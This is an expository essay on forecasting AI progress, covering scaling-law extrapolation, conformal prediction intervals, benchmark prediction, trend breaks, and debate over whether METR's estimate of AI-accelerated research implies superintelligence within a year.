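OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most famous prediction of this kind. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training started, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, without using any partial results from the run. The prediction was very accurate, although the evidence is a chart with no stated error or interval.

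The open-source project Marin recently trained a series of models called Delphi with a fixed recipe and pre-registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the largest run. At the scale of Chinchilla, a 0.2% error in loss would be equivalent to about 15% more or less compute.

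Delphi is also one of the four datasets in *Ambiguous Fits*. The two results are compatible, because a standard fit can predict a value close to the actual result even if other curves fit the data equally well and miss badly. A developer can't tell from the fit alone whether its prediction will be close.

*Predict before you train* (2026) reports five such tests in particle physics. A law fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations predicted the results of five later models, the largest trained with 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

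*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) made harder predictions, because some of its runs repeated the same data up to 64 times. It fitted a scaling law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicted the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used in the fit. An error of that size is too large for most decisions about compute, although the paper concludes that the law transfers cleanly.

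Developers have more reason to publish successes than failures, so these cases probably overstate how well scaling laws extrapolate.

### Putting a range on the forecast

An error of 0.01 in the exponent on compute changes the predicted loss above the irreducible level by about 5% after a 100-fold increase in compute and by about 10% after a 10,000-fold increase. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that estimating the irreducible loss adds uncertainty, which is correlated with errors in the other estimates.

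Published intervals often cover only part of the uncertainty in a prediction. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) resampled its held-out results 10,000 times but kept the fitted laws fixed. It states that its intervals therefore leave out uncertainty from random seeds and from fitting the laws. The intervals show how much the measured error depends on which held-out runs were averaged.

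Refitting the law to resampled runs covers the fitting but still leaves out the scatter of a new run around the curve. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore uses conformal prediction, which builds the range from the errors of earlier predictions:

1. Fit the law to the smaller runs.
2. Predict a set of larger runs that have already finished, and record the errors.
3. Set the width of the range so that it would have contained, for example, 90% of those runs.

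This method assumes that the next error comes from the same population as the recorded ones, though it doesn't require bell-shaped errors. *Practical Scaling Laws* therefore chooses the runs for step 2 in the direction of the extrapolation. If a developer wants to predict a model with much more data, those runs should also have more data than the ones in the fit. But errors from runs at 10 times the fitted compute may be of little use in predicting the error at 300 times. A simple 90% range also needs at least nine runs in step 2, which are more expensive than the runs in the fit.

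A developer with fewer large runs can still estimate a minimum for the forecast error. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of four sizes, then refitted the scaling law several times, each time leaving out all runs of one size. It treats the error in predicting the largest size, 680 million parameters, as the minimum to expect in its forecasts for one and two billion.

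### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so it changes smoothly and has little noise, but most users care more about whether a model can solve a problem. To predict this, many developers first use a scaling law to estimate the loss from compute, then use a second curve, usually S-shaped, to estimate the benchmark score from the loss.

In an invented example, the score is 1/(1 + e^(20(L − 2))), where L is the loss, so a model with a loss of 2 gets half the answers right. The three models score about 0%, 3% and 63% at the losses predicted in the first table. The loss falls steadily from each model to the next, but the scores of the two smaller models barely differ.

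Errors in the first step carry over into the second. In the middle of this curve, an error of 0.02 in the loss, about 1%, changes the predicted score by 10 percentage points. If the second step adds an independent error of 8 points, the combined error is √(10² + 8²), or about 13 points. With Hoffmann's original estimates, the predicted score for the largest model would have been 83% instead of 63%.

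The second curve is hard to estimate for the same reason. Suppose its midpoint is really at a loss of 1.97 instead of 2. The 7-billion-parameter model would then score 1.7% instead of 3%, or three right answers instead of six on a 200-question test. That difference is too small to reliably tell the two curves apart, but the forecast for the largest model would fall from 63% to 48%.

In Marin's small Delphi models, accuracy stays near chance while the probability assigned to the correct answer rises smoothly. Marin therefore fits its scaling law to those probabilities and converts them to accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models. This avoids extrapolating from the range where accuracy is flat, but it assumes that the conversion is the same for models with different training data.

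*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 15% to 35%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. To forecast the score, a developer therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

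A developer can also predict benchmark scores directly from compute, without predicting loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) uses the equation −log Q = A/C^α, where C is compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. The paper reports that this equation extrapolates better than the two-step method, whose errors compound. On 12 benchmarks, its predictions for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used to fit it had an average error of 2 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve had a slightly larger average error but did better on six of the 12 benchmarks, so neither was the better choice for every test. These predictions also covered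 a far smaller increase in compute than the loss forecasts did.

### Scores that follow no simple law

OpenAI had used an equation of the same form to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI explains that a small model's success rate is difficult or impossible to estimate when it is very low. The method therefore works worst for abilities that small models lack, which are often the ones a forecaster most wants to predict.

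Some trends reversed. Earlier models had become less accurate on a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew, so extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did well.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how common such irregularities are. They found that only 18 (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell, rose before falling, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

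They also found that the pattern can depend on how researchers set up the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores followed a clean scaling law in one study but rose and fell in another. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data appeared better.

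Lourie and colleagues stress in their later work that loss is much more reliably linked to ability when the training data stay the same. Loss can therefore help a developer compare two designs trained on the same text, but not predict the effect of better data.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict benchmark accuracy with a range around each prediction. Its 80% ranges were roughly right on average, containing 77.6% of the results. That average covers many tasks, so the ranges for a single irregular task could still be much too narrow. Before relying on a forecast for a particular benchmark, a developer should check whether small runs predict a larger run's score on that benchmark.

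## How far ahead a fitted trend can be carried

Least-squares intervals, bootstraps and random walks all rely on the assumption that future models will come from the same process as past ones. A developer who predicts a large training run from small ones can keep the recipe fixed, but a forecaster who extends an industry-wide trend has no control over the companies, which will change their methods, budgets and aims before the forecast date. A longer forecast leaves more time for such changes, so the assumption is more likely to fail.

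### Intervals that need no particular curve

The weakest useful version of the assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order of the observations is equally probable. Capability scores aren't exchangeable, because the highest ones come last, but the errors of a forecasting method might be. If its last 19 errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is no more likely than any other to be the largest.

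Conformal prediction, which the scaling-law researchers used to put ranges on large runs, needs only this assumption. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give the rule for the width in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. For a coverage of 1 − α, the analyst sorts the n errors on held-out data from smallest to largest, takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and extends the range by that amount on each side of the new prediction.

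With 19 old errors and a target of 90%, the 18th smallest error sets the range. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 18th old error is 18/20, or 90%. This holds even if the curve has the wrong shape, because the larger errors it makes widen the range.

Setting a prediction range from past forecast errors requires a fair number of them. If an analyst has 12 models and uses half of them to fit the trend, only six errors remain. The next error has a one in seven chance of exceeding all six, so no finite range based on them can guarantee more than 86% coverage. The errors also have to come from forecasts made equally far ahead, because errors tend to be larger at three years than at three months.

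### How much coverage a change can cost

Barber and colleagues worked out how much coverage the method can lose when exchangeability fails. They compare the real sequence of errors with one in which the new error has swapped places with an old one. Under exchangeability, the swap makes no difference to the probabilities. Otherwise, they measure the difference by the total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With equal weight on all past errors, the bound is

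loss of coverage ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1)

where dᵢ is the distance caused by swapping the new error with the i-th old one. If the errors are independent and the distance between the distributions of an old error and the new one is δ, then dᵢ is at most 2δ − δ².

Suppose a trend is known to rise by 2 doublings a year, models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and a forecaster has 19 past errors. Just after the data end, the pace rises to 3 doublings a year.

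| Time since the change | Gap between old and new trend | δ | Coverage the bound guarantees | Actual coverage of the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 doublings | 0.06 | 79% | 86% |
| 6 months | 0.5 doublings | 0.21 | 55% | 75% |
| 12 months | 1 doubling | 0.57 | 13% | 40% |

In the six-month row, each dᵢ is at most 0.37. Multiplying this by 19/20 gives a maximum coverage loss of 35 percentage points, leaving 55%. The bound is pessimistic at six months, but after a year the actual coverage is also poor.

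A real forecaster couldn't fill in either of the last two columns, because δ depends on the distribution of errors that haven't happened yet. Barber and colleagues say that anyone who uses the method is implicitly assuming that the distances are small. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that no one can guarantee coverage for an arbitrary future distribution, and that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing both distributions. It offers estimates that use new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. That may help a hospital with a new group of patients, but a forecaster has no such cases for the AI models of 2029, which don't exist yet. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) generally gives tighter bounds by using a smaller distance, but that distance also depends on the future distribution.

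Barber and colleagues propose giving recent errors more weight. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal ranges fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of weighted ranges stayed near it. Weighting works when the drift has already started to show in the errors. In the example above, the change comes after the last observation, so every past error is equally out of date and weighting would not help.

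### Five ways the process can change

Shortages of money, electricity or chips would slow the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's estimates already imply some strain. Training compute grows 5× a year, but the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. Longer training runs contribute another 1.4× a year. If growth in the total stock of chips slows to the same rate as sales, the largest run has to use a share of that stock that grows by 5/(2.5 × 1.4), or about 1.4×, every year to sustain the 5× trend. Once runs stop getting longer, that share has to double every year, which can't go on for long. If the share then stops rising, compute grows 2.5× a year and reaches about 16 times its starting level after three years, instead of 125 times.

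Changes in funding can speed up or slow down a trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos model may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain. Anthropic's revenue helps pay for that compute, and Todd adds that its revenue growth might slow to the industry's rate now that the company has caught up with OpenAI, though it is too early to tell. If the increase in compute was temporary, a forecaster who fitted a line through the jump would be treating a one-off increase as continuing growth.

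A new training method usually steepens a capability trend, at least for a while, as reasoning models did in 2024. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning making progress easier, apart from any increase in research effort. Such a gain can fade once developers have exhausted the method, and the earlier data don't show when the next gain will arrive.

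AI that speeds up AI research also steepens the trend, and could keep steepening it, since better AI would speed up research further. The best evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the statistical estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR was right to consider values outside its interval, which covers only the scatter in one index. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The size of the effect surprised specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year.

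A legal limit on training or on automated research would slow the trend, perhaps abruptly. Data recorded without such a limit can't be used to predict how strict one would be. Lifland and colleagues make their November forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, wants governments to consider pausing or pacing frontier development. A forecast of very fast progress may itself persuade a government to prevent that progress.

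The last cause is that developers train towards benchmarks, which raises scores faster than general ability and steepens the measured trend until there is little left to gain. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that researchers have documented test questions leaking into training data across widely used tests. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4×. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap, and they would justify different forecasts. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

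### Superintelligence within a year

The most dramatic recent extrapolation starts from METR's assessment. In November 2026, Cotra argued that, taken at face value, the speed-up "naively" implies extreme superintelligence within a year, meaning AI far beyond human ability in every field. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes the central passage. The argument has five premises:

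- Anthropic's capability progress is now nearly twice as fast as before.
- AI's contribution to research is what keeps it at that pace.
- About a year's worth of progress took the company from a modest acceleration to this one.
- The acceleration is smooth, so another year's worth will double the pace again.
- The limits of software efficiency are still very far away.

If the pace doubles with each year's worth of progress, measured at the original pace, then after the first doubling the next year's worth takes six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. The total time, 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, approaches 12 months.

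| Months from now | Pace compared with the old one | Progress since now, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2× | 0 |
| 6 | 4× | 1 |
| 9 | 8× | 2 |
| 10.5 | 16× | 3 |
| 11.25 | 32× | 4 |
| 12 | Infinite | Infinite |

After more than 11 months, AI would have made only four years of progress at the old pace. All further progress would come in the last three weeks. If superintelligence is ten old-pace years away, the tenth year of progress would have to take less than nine hours, including any training runs. If something, such as the time needed to run experiments, capped progress at eight times the old pace, the ten years of progress would take 21 months.

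The conclusion depends on the fourth premise. If each doubling of the pace needs 1.5 times as much progress as the last, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before instead of half as long, and together they take 24 months. If each needs 1.8 times as much, they take five years. If each needs twice as much, the pace doubles every six months and never becomes infinite. The end date of the *AI 2027* curve likewise depended on how much shorter each doubling was than the one before. The data here contain roughly one doubling of the pace, so nobody can estimate from them how the doubling time changes.

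The third premise is also uncertain. In the 12 months that METR measured, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. If it took all of that progress to double the pace to its present level, and each further doubling takes the same amount, the next doubling will take one year and each later one half as long as the one before, for a total of two years.

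Cotra calls the result a naive extrapolation and says that progress would eventually reach the ceiling on software efficiency. Häggström reports that Cotra still wants people to take the estimate seriously, because it isn't clear which way more realistic assumptions would move it. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, is influenced by the same evidence and puts the probability of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, which is far from certain but extremely high for an event of this kind.

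Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the second premise. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an important cause of the speed-up, but not faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more experimental compute. In Greenblatt's forecasting model, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would speed up progress by 1.24×, even if AI helped no more than before. The speed-up is less self-reinforcing when more of it comes from added compute.

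Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers many times faster. If AI made each of them seven times faster, the company should prefer firing 98% of them to giving up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to have frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3×. The total speed-up from AI is probably larger, since GPT-5.2 was already a considerable help, but Tadepalli doesn't expect it to be much larger.

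Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first stage has turned out much stronger than Davidson expected. At the second stage, a doubling of the pace without a compute bottleneck rules out the view that compute already severely limits research. A later bottleneck remains plausible, and Davidson always considered that more likely. The smooth-acceleration premise is that no stage weakens as the pace rises, but present evidence doesn't cover those faster paces.

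Linch cites extrapolations that reach superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubling of the pace was a one-time jump. Whether the acceleration compounds therefore moves the earliest dates by a year or two. Tadepalli's other objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while superintelligence might also need data from fields where such data are slow to collect. If so, the earliest dates would move further.

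### Trends or drivers?

A forecaster can also model the drivers of progress: compute, data, research labour and the difficulty of the tasks themselves. Cotra's argument is a very small model of this kind. The advantages of a fitted trend are that it has only two or three coefficients, anyone can check it against new data, and it helps keep intuition in check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Todd's own forecasts beat most of the others, but the figures that only continued the trend were also too low. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 was too low as well, but the unadjusted trend since 2019 would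 have done worse, at somewhat less than 20 hours.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues for forecasting from the drivers of progress. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but for tasks it can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and forecasters tend to imagine a better version of the present. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked experts how far AI had come towards human level in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take a century or more. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do omitted programming and mathematics.

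Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a learning algorithm of human ability can exist. Finding one might take anywhere from the compute developers have already used, which is at most about 10³⁰ operations, to the 10⁴⁵ operations that might be enough to repeat evolution's search. Erdil treats each factor of ten in this range as equally likely. If cumulative compute grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it covers 3 of the 15 factors of ten, which gives a probability of 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning, but thinks the real figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

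A defender of trends can reply that most of Erdil's failed examples were guesses about which tasks AI would do next, not fitted curves. The brain-based number also depends heavily on an upper limit that nobody can test. With a limit of 10³⁵, the same calculation gives 60% before halving. Erdil's side can answer that a fitted trend assumes continuity, which is equally untestable but less visible.

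More elaborate forecasting models have the same weakness. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts a model by Lifland and colleagues to separate the skill of predicting which small experiments will work at scale from the skill of judging whether a measured gain is real. In this version, AI matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task in June 2027 if both skills improve by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. If judgement of gains improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date is February 2029. No public data series measures this rate of improvement, yet changing it moves the forecast by 20 months.

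A fitted trend is the better starting point for forecasting a year or so ahead, if current models already partly reach the target. Forecasts over longer periods, or of abilities that AI doesn't yet have, need a model of the factors driving progress, because the trend may not continue. Such a model is mainly useful for showing which assumptions the forecast date depends on, and the date itself is less reliable than the model's detail suggests.

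### Setting a limit on the distance

The length of the data sets a rough limit on how far ahead a trend can be carried. In the formula for a random walk with drift, error in the estimated growth rate outweighs future shocks once the forecast covers more steps than the data. Only data since the last break in the trend count toward that length. Anyone who extends the ECI's pace since reasoning models appeared has about 27 months of data. The fast part of OpenAI's loss series covers less than a year, so it can't support a forecast for 2029.

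Past forecast errors show how much wider the prediction interval should be than the one the formula gives. A forecast made 21 months ahead using METR's seven-month doubling time missed the November 2026 time horizon of about 40 hours by a factor of five. If the next 21-month forecast error is exchangeable with that one, it has an even chance of being smaller. Extending the 3.6-month doubling time by another 21 months, to August 2028, gives about 2,300 hours, more than a working year. A factor of five either way gives a range of roughly 450 to 11,000 hours, which is only a 50% range because it rests on one past error. More scored forecasts at the same distance would allow a higher confidence level.

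Forecasts should also state the inputs they depend on. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how a timeline changes under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching some level by 2029 without a policy slowdown, a 10% chance with one, and a 25% chance that a slowdown happens. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Publishing all four numbers lets a reader who expects a slowdown recalculate the overall probability. It also makes the forecast easier to score, because a miss after a slowdown doesn't count against the 60% estimate, which assumed no slowdown.

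A forecaster should write down what observation would make them stop relying on the trend. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's forecast. It makes the prediction precise enough to be proved false and describes what the path to 2027 would have to look like. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

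One workable rule is to drop a fitted trend when two models in a row fall beyond the same end of its 90% prediction interval. If the trend still holds and the errors are independent, the probability of this is 2 × 0.05², or 0.5%, for any consecutive pair, so ten new models produce a false alarm at most 4.5% of the time. If the true trend has moved to the edge of the interval, the rule detects the change within four models about half the time. False alarms are more common when errors carry over from one model to the next, and the forecaster can estimate how much more common by simulation. After an alarm, only data from the suspected change onward are usable, and forecasts from them should extend only a short way ahead until more models arrive.
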